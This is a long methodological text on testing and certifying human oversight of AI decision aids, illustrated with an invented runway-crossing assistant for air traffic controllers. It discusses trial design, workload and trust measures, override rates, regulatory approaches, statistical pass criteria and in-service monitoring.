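An accurate assistant and an excellent controller can still perform badly as a pair, so testing each separately is not enough. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) argues that testers have focused on the technology's performance and reliability and neglected how operators' use of it may change that performance.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) assessed AI agents with the help of expert instructors, using a simulator curriculum that a regulator has certified for trainee controllers. This is a realistic test of how well an AI directs traffic, but it does not show whether a controller supervising the AI would notice its mistakes.

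### Choosing and training the participants

Students are much easier to recruit than controllers. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, for instance, reports on 204 undergraduates who ran a simulated air traffic sector for course credit or money. A sample of that size can show how people in general respond to automation, but students have none of the habits, good or bad, that a controller forms over ten years.

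For the runway-crossing assistant, the supplier should recruit a representative group of licensed controllers from several airports and record how many declined to take part. If only enthusiasts volunteer, the trial will provide little evidence about controllers who dislike the assistant but have to use it.

The participants then need the same training as future users. If towers plan a two-hour course, the supplier's engineers should not coach the participants for two days. The trainer should point out the assistant's typical mistakes only if the real course will. Participants still need enough practice to find the controls without thinking, or the trial will measure how quickly they learn the display.

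### Building the scenarios

A trial needs normal, degraded and misleading scenarios. In a normal scenario, the assistant works and the traffic is ordinary. In a degraded one, something has visibly failed, such as a camera. In a misleading one, everything appears to work but the assistant gives a wrong permission. Misleading scenarios are the most important for testing oversight, since the controller has no cue to start checking.

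*Remote Tower Air Traffic Controller Multimodal Fatigue Detection* describes three simulated remote tower scenarios that make a useful starting set. The routine scenario has three arrivals and four departures, with at most two aircraft taxiing at once. The busy scenario has eight arrivals and eight departures, with up to five aircraft taxiing at once. The third has the same light traffic as the first, but one aircraft breaks down and the controller has to reroute the others around it. The researchers presented the breakdown less often than the other scenarios to keep the mix realistic.

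They also kept the weather the same throughout, which makes sense in a study of fatigue because it makes the conditions comparable. Keeping the weather the same would be a mistake in a trial of the crossing assistant, because its cameras may work worst at dusk and in rain.

The supplier should take the wrong permissions from mistakes the assistant makes on recorded traffic. If the testers insert errors at random, many will be obvious, such as a permission to cross directly in front of an aircraft in full view. Real errors are more likely where the controller also finds the situation hard to judge. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment on avoiding ship collisions, reproduced this by making the automation err more often on harder problems.

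Errors should also be as rare as in service, or as close to that as the trial's length allows, because a controller who has just caught three mistakes in ten minutes will check the next permission more carefully than usual.

### Comparing with and without the AI

The results mean little without a baseline, so each controller should handle equivalent traffic with and without the assistant. Half of them should start without it, so that practice and tiredness do not favour one condition. The testers should also score the assistant alone on the same traffic, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. This third comparison takes little extra effort.

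Operators' schedules can make a complete comparison impossible. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes trials in which military specialists looked for undersea threats with an imperfect aid that marked possible targets. They worked with and without the aid while alert, but only with it while tired, because they were available for a limited training period and could not repeat the overnight sessions. The researchers therefore had to compare the tired results with those of an earlier study. A certifier should treat such a comparison with more caution, because the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to the aid.

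### Task outcome and time

The most direct measure is whether the operator prevented the harm. In the tower, a veto succeeds if the taxiing pilot confirms it before reaching the runway. Testers should score the controller's action as well as the final outcome, since a collision may be avoided only because the landing pilot saw the other aircraft and climbed away.

Average response times can also mislead, because a mistaken permission that the controller never vetoes has no response time. A controller who catches only the obvious mistakes may have a faster average than a colleague who also catches the difficult ones. The report should therefore give the number of misses next to the times, and the testers should decide before the first session how to count a veto that comes too late.

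### Workload

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), published in 1988. After a task, the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly she thinks she performed. In the original method, she then goes through all 15 pairs of these items and chooses the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. The number of times she chooses an item becomes its weight.

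The table shows invented answers from one controller.

| Item | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Poor performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 290 | 15 | 970 |

Her weighted score is 970 ÷ 15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which here gives 290 ÷ 6, or about 48. If a criterion requires workload below 60, she would fail with the weighted score and pass with the simple average, so the criterion has to specify the method.

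The questionnaire also depends on memory. A controller who had 50 quiet minutes and 10 frantic ones may report a moderate workload, even though the frantic minutes are when she would miss a wrong permission. Asking for a quick rating every few minutes captures the peak but gives her one more thing to do. A low score can also be a bad sign, since it may mean she has stopped checking.

Sensor measurements do not depend on memory. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes a remote tower assistant called APSARA that uses brain activity and skin conductance to assess a controller's workload, stress and vigilance. APSARA is part of the TRUSTY project, and its technology readiness is still low. Such measurements may show that a controller is working hard, but they cannot show whether she is working on the right problem.

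### Situation awareness

To measure situation awareness, testers can freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator questions. Mica Endsley developed this technique in the 1980s. The questions should cover all three parts of awareness: which aircraft have permission to cross, whether any two of them are in conflict, and which will reach the runway first. The testers then compare the answers with the simulator's record.

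Freezing interrupts the work. It also tests the controller's memory, but in a real tower she could look at the display, and she may have no reason to memorise information she knows where to find. She may also infer from the questions what the testers consider important and begin to watch for it.

Testers can instead leave the screens on, ask questions, and time the answers. A controller who is following the traffic should answer faster than one who has to search for the information. *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* used questions in a tower simulator and recorded the responses and reaction times. The researchers also tracked participants' eyes and heart rhythms to try to predict their awareness. If such predictions become reliable, testers could measure awareness with fewer interruptions.

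Good awareness of the traffic doesn't guarantee good oversight. A controller may know where every aircraft is and still assume there is a reason for the assistant's permission.

### Trust on a questionnaire and reliance in practice

In trust questionnaires, operators rate how far they agree with statements such as "the system is reliable". These questionnaires are cheap and can reveal why operators don't use a tool, but they cannot replace a record of what operators do.

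One reason is that trust only partly determines behaviour. A controller who distrusts the assistant may still let a wrong permission through because another pilot is talking to her, and one who trusts it may check every permission because her manager insists.

A single score also doesn't show when an operator trusts the system. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, found that controllers work safely with tools that are not completely dependable, because they learn from experience and from talking with colleagues when to rely on each one. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) adds that controllers continuously reassess their tools, as they do their colleagues and institutions. Suppose a controller trusts the crossing assistant completely at noon, when it works well, and hardly at all at dusk, when it works badly.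 She is relying on it sensibly, but she might give it the same four out of seven on the questionnaire as a colleague who has mild doubts all day and never acts on them.

A score also can't show whether the assistant deserves that much trust. Buçinca and colleagues found that operators can even prefer the worse design.

Behavioural measures count two errors separately. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* defines misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice. To count them, testers have to know which advice was incorrect.

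The questionnaire can then help explain the behaviour. If controllers say they distrust the assistant but still accept most of its wrong permissions, telling them to be more sceptical will probably not help. They may need a better display or more time.

### Two controllers with the same override rate

The override rate is the share of an AI's outputs that the operator rejects. It is a weak measure of oversight because it doesn't take into account which outputs were wrong, though this also makes it easy for software to calculate. In an invented trial of the crossing assistant, for example, two controllers each supervise 200 permissions, 20 of which are wrong.

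| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong permissions vetoed (of 20) | 14 (70%) | 2 (10%) |
| Correct permissions vetoed (of 180) | 9 (5%) | 21 (11.7%) |
| All vetoes (of 200) | 23 (11.5%) | 23 (11.5%) |
| Wrong permissions let through | 6 | 18 |
| Permissions handled correctly (of 200) | 185 | 161 |

Both controllers override the assistant 11.5% of the time, but A catches 70% of its errors and B only 10%. B's 23 vetoes caught 2 wrong permissions, and 23 vetoes chosen at random would have caught 2.3 on average. Her vetoes are almost unrelated to whether the assistant is right, even though they make her look like an active supervisor.

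The assistant alone would have handled 180 permissions correctly. Controller A raises the number to 185, while B lowers it to 161, mostly by delaying aircraft that could have crossed safely. These totals count a needless delay and a dangerous crossing equally. An authority would give far more weight to the dangerous crossings, and B prevents only two of those.

Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell a signal from noise, can separate a controller's ability to recognise errors from her general willingness to veto. Its measure of ability is called d′ ("d prime"):

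d′ = z(share of wrong permissions vetoed) − z(share of correct permissions vetoed)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For A, d′ is 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.2. For B, it is −1.28 − (−1.19), or about −0.1. A score of zero means the controller cannot tell wrong permissions from correct ones. If B's manager told her to veto twice as many permissions, she would catch a few more errors and delay many more aircraft, but her d′ would stay near zero.

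The override rate alone therefore does not measure oversight. A manager who required controllers to override between 5% and 15% of permissions would accept both A and B. An override rate of zero is as ambiguous as a log with no stops. A sudden change in the rate can still justify an investigation, but somebody then has to check which overrides were right.

### A published simulation with professional controllers

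*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that resolves conflicts between aircraft. The participants were 11 professional controllers with an average of 15 years' experience and 10 students in the final stage of training at ENAC, the French civil aviation school. Most of the professionals were instructors, and some had left controlling for research or training jobs.

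The AI used a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of routes, keeps mostly the best, and combines and alters them to find better ones. It scored each set on how long any conflicts lasted, how long the routes were and how many changes of direction the controller would have to order. The controllers saw its solutions on two displays. The "black box" display showed the recommended routes and the instructions to give the pilots. The "heatmap" display also showed the alternatives that the algorithm had explored, so a controller could see, for example, that one aircraft had to turn left but another could also continue straight ahead.

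The researchers measured workload from brain activity and used questionnaires to assess participants' views of the AI. The heatmap significantly reduced workload and made both students and experienced controllers more willing to use the system. The students reported a greater effect of the AI on their work performance than the controllers did.

This is useful evidence for a designer choosing between two displays, but weaker evidence for a certifier, because the study's hypotheses concerned workload, acceptance and intention to use, not whether participants caught wrong solutions. Lower workload could mean that the heatmap helped participants understand a solution faster, or that it reassured them enough to check less. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding solutions that look plausible but bring two aircraft too close together, then comparing how many of them participants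 reject with each display.

An experiment closer to the crossing assistant had a similar gap. ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes a simulation in which 17 expert controllers managed traffic at Toulouse airport while remotely supervising a second airfield, where an AI detected events from video and sound. Dividing their attention made the task demanding and realistic. ENAC says the experiment was meant to study trust and interaction, not to measure controllers' performance. An applicant who cites a trial with real controllers and a realistic simulator may therefore still have no evidence on whether controllers catch the AI's errors.

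### From checklists to experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe ways to test compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act, ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist covers items such as whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time, and researchers record whether the overseers detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

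Checklists are quick, and auditors already know how to use them. But organisations can satisfy them without effective oversight, and Langer and colleagues point out that no list can be complete, because someone could always add another item, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. Experiments provide evidence of whether oversight works, but they need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result from one workplace may not apply in another. It may take several studies to reach a reliable conclusion about, for example, the best kind of explanation.

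The table adds an intermediate option, a test on recorded cases.

| Method | What it takes | What it can prove | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | An assessor, the documents and the product | A function, instruction or training record exists | For facts that inspection can settle, or where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse |
| Recorded cases | Cases with known answers and an hour or two from each operator | Operators can tell right outputs from wrong ones when they examine them | For unhurried work in which every output gets a proper review |
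| Realistic trial | Operators, a simulator and specialists for weeks or months | How often operators notice and correct errors in time, under the conditions tested | For work in which a missed or late intervention can cause serious harm |

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as EASA's questions on agency did for the crossing assistant. The severity of a missed error is a better reason to require an experiment than an unclear checklist result.

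The cost of these tests is a serious objection, especially for small companies. If 16 controllers each spend two days in the simulator, the tower loses 32 working days before anyone has analysed the data. To reduce the cost, a supplier can first use the checklist to find missing functions and recorded cases to find confusing displays, then book the simulator only when the design passes both checks.

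Some requirements are hard to test on any budget because people disagree about the right answer. Everyone can agree that an aircraft should not cross in front of a landing one, but whether a recruitment tool has treated a candidate fairly may depend on which definition of fairness the assessor uses. Langer and colleagues note that a system cannot satisfy all the definitions at once. Testers could still plant indisputable errors, such as a low ranking for a candidate whose degree the system misread, because reviewers who miss those are unlikely to catch subtler unfairness.

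An organisation should describe its test and pass mark before it collects any data. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, it could justify almost any form of oversight afterwards as the best possible.

### What the standards and official guidance add

Official guidance increasingly supports testing operators and AI together. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental testing, calls testing critical in areas such as human-systems integration, human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches what the system can do. One reason it gives is that finding problems in these areas during development avoids costly rework.

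The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has guidance on testing human systems integration, the fit between a system and the people who use and support it. The guidance is organised around 13 concepts, which help a test planner spot omissions, such as a trial that measures workload but not reliance. The planner still has to turn each relevant concept into a scenario, a measure and a pass mark, and 13 separate scores would not show whether a controller vetoed the critical permission.

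When the operator has little or no role during the mission, trials should mainly test the people who set the system's limits beforehand. A trial could, for example, ask them to choose an operating area for a drone and check whether they exclude the conditions it cannot handle. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers such systems and calls for repeated evaluation as their capabilities grow.

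The HFES standard on testing people and AI together, HAISTE, is at an early stage. HFES set up the working group in October 2024 and published the proposal in August 2025. Under the proposal, tests should consider three things: how the AI behaves and whether people can achieve their goals with it, whether they detect and handle its mistakes, and how its presence changes their own performance. The planned chapters include scenario development, testbeds, and methods and metrics.

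HAISTE will not cover tests of the AI alone, software security, privacy or legal compliance. HFES describes it as a guidance standard for industry, although its intended readers include certification bodies.

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, deals with automation bias more directly. DIN's contents list has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The separate testing clause is valuable because Article 14 mentions only awareness. But both clauses start on the same page as the next topic, so they are unlikely to contain a detailed procedure.

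A convincing test for automation bias needs a baseline without AI. Suppose controllers working alone wrongly approve 5% of unsafe crossings. When the assistant gives permission for the same crossings, they fail to veto 15%. The 5% reflects the difficulty of the task, and the other ten percentage points are the harm done by the wrong permissions. Some of that harm may not be automation bias, since a controller may recognise the mistake but run out of time to cancel it. Testers should therefore allow equal time in both conditions and count late vetoes separately.

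### Rare errors, watchful participants and short trials

A trial with 20 wrong permissions out of 200 shows whether controllers can recognise the assistant's mistakes. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would notice one mistake in 10,000 permissions. At that rate, a tester would need about 200,000 permissions to observe 20 errors, which would take almost three years at an airport with 200 crossings a day.

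Making errors more frequent in a test saves time but changes how operators behave. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. These percentages do not transfer to the tower, because supervising a runway is a different task, but they are a good reason to expect controller A to catch fewer than 70% of errors when errors become rare.

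The supplier could divide the trial into two parts. The first would be a short session with many errors, to show which kinds of mistake controllers can recognise. In the second, each controller would handle hours of correct permissions before a single wrong one. This part needs many more participants because it yields only one result per controller, but it tests them in conditions much closer to real work.

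Participants also know they are in a test, so they expect something to go wrong, and nobody will die if they miss it. The pilots and controllers in the HAIKU trials were careful partly because they knew they were using a prototype. Testers can avoid announcing when, or whether, the assistant will fail, as long as participants agree to this beforehand and get a full explanation afterwards. Even so, a controller who catches one planted error will look for the next, so testers should report results for each person's first error separately from those for later errors.

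Short trials leave operators little time to get bored or form habits. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes an air traffic simulation with three eight-minute phases: one with high automation, one with low automation and one in which the automation malfunctioned. The sector held more than 15 aircraft on average, with up to three conflicts at once. Researchers can learn from this how controllers cope with a sudden change under pressure, but not how they behave after three months without an error from the assistant.

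Frequent errors, alert participants and short sessions probably all help operators catch a larger share of mistakes in a trial than they will in service. Unfamiliarity with the system has the opposite effect, since a controller may miss an error on her second day that she would recognise after a year. A failed trial is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one, unless the participants are still struggling with the display. If fresh, well-trained controllers who expect mistakes miss 30% of them, tired controllers who expect none are unlikely to do better.

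## Deciding whether the test results are good enough

Suppose 20 controllers each cancel one wrong permission in the simulator, and all finish within the 26 seconds that the redesigned crossing assistant allows. The supplier reports a 100% success rate, but an assessor still has to decide whether this result supports a finding of compliance. Car makers use a pass rate for such decisions, medical device regulators examine every serious error, and nuclear regulators compare crews' performance with criteria set before the test.

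### A pass rate for drivers

Under ISO 26262, a car manufacturer rates each hazard that an electronic fault could cause. It considers how often people are exposed to the situation, how severe the injuries would be and how controllable the situation is. Controllability, as Autonomous Vehicle International explains it, is the ability of a driver or passenger to override the automation and avoid injury. The usual boundaries between the classes are:

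| Class | Share of drivers who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|
| C0 | Practically all |
| C1 | 99% or more |
| C2 | 90% or more |
| C3 | Less than 90% |

The class helps determine how rigorous the engineering must be, but it does not alone decide whether the car passes. A common and life-threatening hazard in class C3 requires the highest of the standard's four integrity levels, and each better class lowers the requirement by one level. A manufacturer that overestimates its drivers will therefore put less effort into preventing the fault they cannot handle.

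Two laboratories can apply a pass rate in the same way, and engineers can use the result directly, but collecting the evidence is harder. Under the standard's annex, 20 drivers who all pass are adequate evidence for C2, although the annex states that this demonstrates only 85% controllability. It also states that a test for C1 may need too many drivers to be feasible.

### Examining each serious error

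The FDA does not want pass rates for safety-critical tasks. In its 2016 guidance, it explained that validation tests should find the part of the interface that causes an error rather than measure how often the error occurs. The FDA published the current edition, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), in August. The new edition does not fundamentally change what the agency expects of these tests, according to *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Emergo by UL.

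The minimum of 15 participants per user group is suited to finding problems. The FDA cites a 2003 study by Faulkner of 60 software users, in which samples of 15 users found 97% of the known problems on average and always at least 90%. Rare problems are harder to find. Israelski's *Basing Acceptance Criteria on Inferential Statistics versus Qualitative Analyses* gives a formula for the chance that a problem will appear in a test. With 15 participants, the chance is 79% for a problem that affects one user in ten and 14% for a problem that affects one in a hundred.

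In one of the FDA's invented examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. Interviews show that the options on the screen confused them. Two other participants describe the same confusion although they made no error, so their difficulty would not have shown up in a pass rate. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the test.

The FDA can also accept an error after the examination. For example, some users of a blood glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They know the risk but have always done it that way. A new interface would probably not change their habit, and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk of infection.

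Israelski, who directed human factors work at the drug company AbbVie, says the FDA took this approach because manufacturers would set a target, such as 90% of new users programming a pump within five minutes, and then claim to have beaten it without explaining the failures they observed. The supplier of the crossing assistant could do the same with a 95% target, even if every late intervention happened at dusk.

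However, the FDA's approach does not show how large the remaining risk is, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether it is acceptable. The reviewers also don't see every test. The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), which took effect in August 2026, requires a full report with new test results from a manufacturer that gives an implanted pump's programmer a new touchscreen. A manufacturer that improves a lesion detector's algorithm without changing its interface needs to submit only a short justification and summary. The new algorithm may make different mistakes, and the FDA may have no new evidence that doctors can catch them.

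### Criteria fixed before the crews arrive

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses both fixed criteria and error analysis. Its review guide, NUREG-0711, describes "integrated system validation", in which representative crews work through normal operations and accidents in a realistic simulator. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) still cite the guide's third revision, from 2012, as the source of the NRC's detailed review procedures.

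For each scenario, the applicant must specify the measures beforehand, give a criterion for each and explain where the criterion came from. It must also separate pass/fail measures from diagnostic ones. For example, whether the crew restores cooling in time could be a pass/fail measure, while the crew's workload could help explain a failure. The NRC rejects submissions that merely promise to work out the detailed method later.

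If a crew fails a pass/fail measure, the applicant must fix the problem before the design can be accepted. The applicant should normally test the fix with the same method that revealed the problem. The applicant must also consider small problems together, because several faults that are tolerable individually may make a display unsafe when combined.

The guide includes several safeguards against a favourable interpretation of the results. The validation team must not include anyone who worked on the design, and someone other than the original analysts must check the analysis. The applicant must allow a margin of error because performance may vary more in real use than in the test. The applicant must also document the test's limitations, such as the fact that safety and productivity don't conflict in a simulator.

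This is the best of these models for the crossing assistant. The supplier cannot change the pass mark after seeing the results, and the diagnostic measures can show why a controller was late. But the NRC asks the applicant to document the statistical basis for its conclusion, so the applicant still has to argue that it tested enough people.

### How much twenty successes prove

If controllers succeed in all of n independent trials, the lower 95% confidence bound on their true success rate is:

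0.05^(1/n)

The lower bound is the success rate at which n successes in n trials would still occur 5% of the time by luck. For 20 trials, it is 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%. The supplier's perfect result is therefore compatible with controllers who would be late about one time in seven.

The table shows how many independent trials it takes to demonstrate a given success rate with 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | To show 90% | To show 95% | To show 99% |
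|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

For the tower criterion that 95% of interventions finish within 26 seconds, the supplier needs 59 successes in 59 trials, or 92 in 93. It has to choose the number of trials before testing starts. A supplier that plans 59 trials, sees one failure and then adds 34 more has given itself a second chance to pass.

A test that allows no failures is shorter but can reject a good design. If the controller's five steps vary independently, about 0.7% of her interventions take longer than 26 seconds, which is far better than the criterion requires. The design would still fail the 59-trial test about one time in three. With 93 trials and one failure allowed, it would fail about 13% of the time, and with 124 trials and two failures allowed, about 5%. A supplier that is confident in its design may therefore prefer a longer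 test.

A criterion should also specify whether the pass mark applies to the observed rate or to the lower confidence bound. If nurses who had to stop a drug pump succeeded in 57 of 60 trials, their observed success rate would be 95%, but the lower bound would be about 88%.

The burden of proof makes a similar difference. Israelski describes an "optimistic" test, in which a product passes unless the data show that it misses its target. With 20 participants and a target of 90%, the product passes even if four people fail. A product with a true success rate of 80% would pass 63% of the time. In a "pessimistic" test, a product passes only if the data show that it meets its target, which takes at least 29 successes for the same 90% target. Israelski recommends statistical targets only for tasks that are not critical to safety. If an authority uses one for a safety function, it should require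 the pessimistic test.

### From 59 trials to 17 controllers

The supplier will want each controller to do several trials, because recruiting controllers is expensive. But ten trials by one controller are not independent. If she is slow to read the display in the first trial, she will probably be slow in the others too.

Statisticians adjust for this with a design effect, which depends on the number of trials per person and on how strongly one person's results resemble each other. With ten trials per controller and a within-person correlation of 0.2, it is:

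1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

Multiplying the 59 trials by 2.8 gives about 166, which requires 17 controllers. This is an approximation because the formula works best for averages in large samples, not for tests with no failures. The correlation is also an assumption, and if every trial succeeds, the pass/fail results can't be used to estimate it because they don't differ between controllers. With a correlation of 0.5, the supplier would need 33 controllers. The supplier could use response times from a pilot study to choose a defensible value for the correlation.

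Stricter thresholds quickly become impractical. Under the same assumptions, showing a 99% success rate would take about 838 trials and 84 controllers. If sessions were long and each included only one wrong permission, even the 95% criterion would require 59 controllers.

The assessor should also look at who failed. Three late interventions by three controllers may be due to the display, but three by the same controller may mean that she needs more training or that the display does not suit people like her. Neither the success rate nor the design effect can distinguish these explanations.

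A supplier that fails may change the display and test again. This is reasonable, but an assessor who sees only the final test can be misled. A design whose true success rate is exactly 95% has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-trial test. If the supplier ran the test ten times, making only cosmetic changes in between, it would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The assessor should therefore ask for the results of every test, including abandoned ones.

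### Where thresholds come from

The NRC's guide lists four possible bases for a criterion. The examples in the table are for the crossing assistant.

| Basis | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement from an engineering analysis | The controller has 26 seconds before the aircraft reaches the runway | It depends on the scenarios the analysts thought of |
| One existing system accepted as a benchmark | Controllers perform at least as well as with an approved assistant | The other assistant may be used in easier traffic |
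| The norm across many earlier systems | Late interventions are no more common than in comparable towers | A new kind of system has few predecessors |
| Expert judgement | Experienced controllers agree that 95% is acceptable | The experts may accept what they are used to |

The hazard analysis is the best source for a time limit because it connects the limit to the harm. The analysis alone does not show how often controllers may miss the limit, because somebody must first decide how much risk is acceptable.

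Aviation regulators made such a decision when they set numerical safety targets for equipment. An older European advisory text, *AMJ25.1309*, starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about 10% of the risk due to failures in aircraft systems. New designs should do no worse, so all such failures together should cause no more than one serious accident in ten million hours. Regulators then assumed about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures per aircraft, which gives each a limit of one in a billion hours. This limit rests on round figures and a judgement that new aircraft should be at least as safe as old ones.

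Current human performance is an attractive benchmark for AI, since few people would want an assistant that makes controllers perform worse. However, the comparison takes a lot of data. Suppose controllers let through 5% of unsafe crossings both with and without the assistant. To have an 80% chance of showing that the assistant raises this rate by no more than two percentage points, the supplier would need nearly 1,500 independent trials in each condition. The benchmark might also be too low if the authority already considers the current error rate a problem.

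The applicant usually proposes the threshold and the authority accepts or rejects it, but ISO 26262 gives manufacturers little help in judging how much risk is acceptable. It defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable according to "valid societal moral concepts", a phrase quoted in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). In practice, the manufacturer's own engineers have to decide what this means. For the tower, the airport and its controllers should at least see the proposed threshold before the authority agrees to it, because they will have to work with the consequences.

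### Can human error have a probability?

Supporters of numerical estimates can point to nuclear power, where analysts include estimated probabilities of operator error in the risk analysis for the whole plant. The NRC wants applicants to check the assumptions behind these estimates in a simulator before they complete the calculation. Without any estimate, an analyst could not tell whether it would be better to spend money on a second pump or a clearer alarm.

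EASA's guidance on flight-crew error, by contrast, states that nobody can reliably predict its probability. The guidance on equipment safety likewise treats calculations of crew error as infeasible. CEN's European handbook on human error in space systems (2021) similarly leaves out quantitative analysis of human behaviour altogether. The chance that a pilot misreads a display depends on her training, her fatigue, the weather and what happened a minute earlier, so a figure from one flight may be wrong for the next.

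An applicant that follows this position can still predict errors systematically. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes a method for predicting what a qualified crew might do wrong or leave out in normal and abnormal conditions. A list of these errors can help the applicant choose test scenarios, even without a probability for each error.

Assessors who refuse to use numbers may rely on an assumption instead. If a safety assessment relies on the crew to correct a failure but assigns no probability to the crew failing to do so, it in effect assumes that they always succeed. FlightGlobal reports that EASA has acknowledged that crews may not respond as assumed during certification. This matters because expecting a particular response can lead the applicant to classify a failure as less severe and therefore set a weaker safety objective. The assumptions about pilots'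 responses on the 737 MAX had this effect.

Purely qualitative findings can also be inconsistent. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* states that showing compliance with requirements on human abilities often involves much interpretation, and that findings may vary. In CATA (2018), a group of aviation authorities noted that they differed on the flight-deck rule even though its text and guidance were harmonised.

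Sample size limits how far a trial can answer EASA's objection. A trial with seventeen controllers can show that people like them succeed at least 95% of the time under the tested conditions, but showing that controllers fail less than once in a million interventions would take about three million independent interventions without a failure.

The safety assessment should then use the lower bound from the trial, not the observed success rate. With a bound of 95%, the supplier has to allow for one late cancellation about every 2.7 years at the airport with 200 crossings a day and one wrong permission in 10,000, even if the controller notices every mistake. The observed rate of 100% would imply that late cancellations never happen. An authority that considers one every 2.7 years too many should ask for the independent radar monitor, because establishing a higher bound for the controller would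 take more trials than most suppliers can afford.

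## Checking the human role after approval

Once the crossing assistant is in service, controllers get used to it, airports add traffic and the supplier retrains the model, so the supplier and the tower have to keep checking whether their assumptions about the controller still hold. They need data for this and should decide what to record before the first day of service.

### What to watch

| What to watch | Possible record in the tower | Why the record can mislead |
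|---|---|---|
| Late or missed interventions | Seconds left when the taxiing pilot confirms a cancellation | A log of cancellations omits the mistakes nobody noticed |
| Acceptance of wrong outputs | Wrong permissions that the controller let stand | Most cause no accident, so nobody reports them |
| Workload | Moving aircraft and radio traffic at the time of each permission | An hourly average hides the worst minutes |
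| Workarounds | Muted alarms, or permissions cancelled and reissued by voice | The log shows what she did but not why |
| Use outside the operational design domain | Hours of use in fog or with a failed camera | The assistant may not detect that it is outside its limits |

Because override rates are misleading, someone has to determine which permissions were wrong. The tower could replay each day's permissions against the radar record, using software separate from the assistant. A person would then review the conflicts the software finds and a sample of the remaining permissions.

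Successful interventions can also reveal problems. With the 26-second limit, the average intervention leaves eight seconds to spare. If that margin shrinks to four seconds over a year, the controllers are getting slower or the traffic is getting heavier, even if every intervention has succeeded.

Workarounds are the hardest problem to find in a log. A controller may mute an alarm because it sounds for every parked aircraft. Confidential reports and tower visits are more likely to reveal that reason than a count of muted alarms. In such a case, the supplier should fix the alarm before the tower retrains the controller. Loss of unaided skill needs a separate test because it doesn't show while the assistant is working.

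### What EXP-09 asks a supplier to record

Under objective EXP-09 in EASA's 2024 concept paper, the applicant should provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after the event, how the AI behaved and interacted with the operator. The recordings have three purposes. The tower examples in the table are invented.

| Purpose | Who uses the data | Example in the tower | Storage |
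|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safe use | The organisation that uses the system, as part of its safety management | Do controllers cancel later at night than by day? | No crash-protected recorder needed |
| Continuous safety assessment | The applicant | Does the light at a new airport differ from the training data, and do controllers catch the resulting mistakes? | No crash-protected recorder needed |
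| Accident or incident investigation | Official safety investigators | What did the controller see and say in the last 20 seconds? | Must keep data for long periods without power; crashworthy memory if the system is airborne |

EASA wants recording to start automatically, no later than the AI does, and continue for as long as the AI operates. The data should show the nature, time and severity of each departure from expected behaviour, and the sequence of inputs and outputs around it. For accident investigations, the data should also show when cooperation between the operator and the AI broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the workstation.

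For each crossing, the tower would need to record the camera images, the permission and when it appeared on the display, the controller's response, and the software version. If the recorder stored only the time the assistant sent the permission, an investigator could not tell whether the controller or the display caused a delay.

A missed intervention is harder to log because nothing happens. The draft European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. A tower could therefore log "conflicting permission, not cancelled" as an event.

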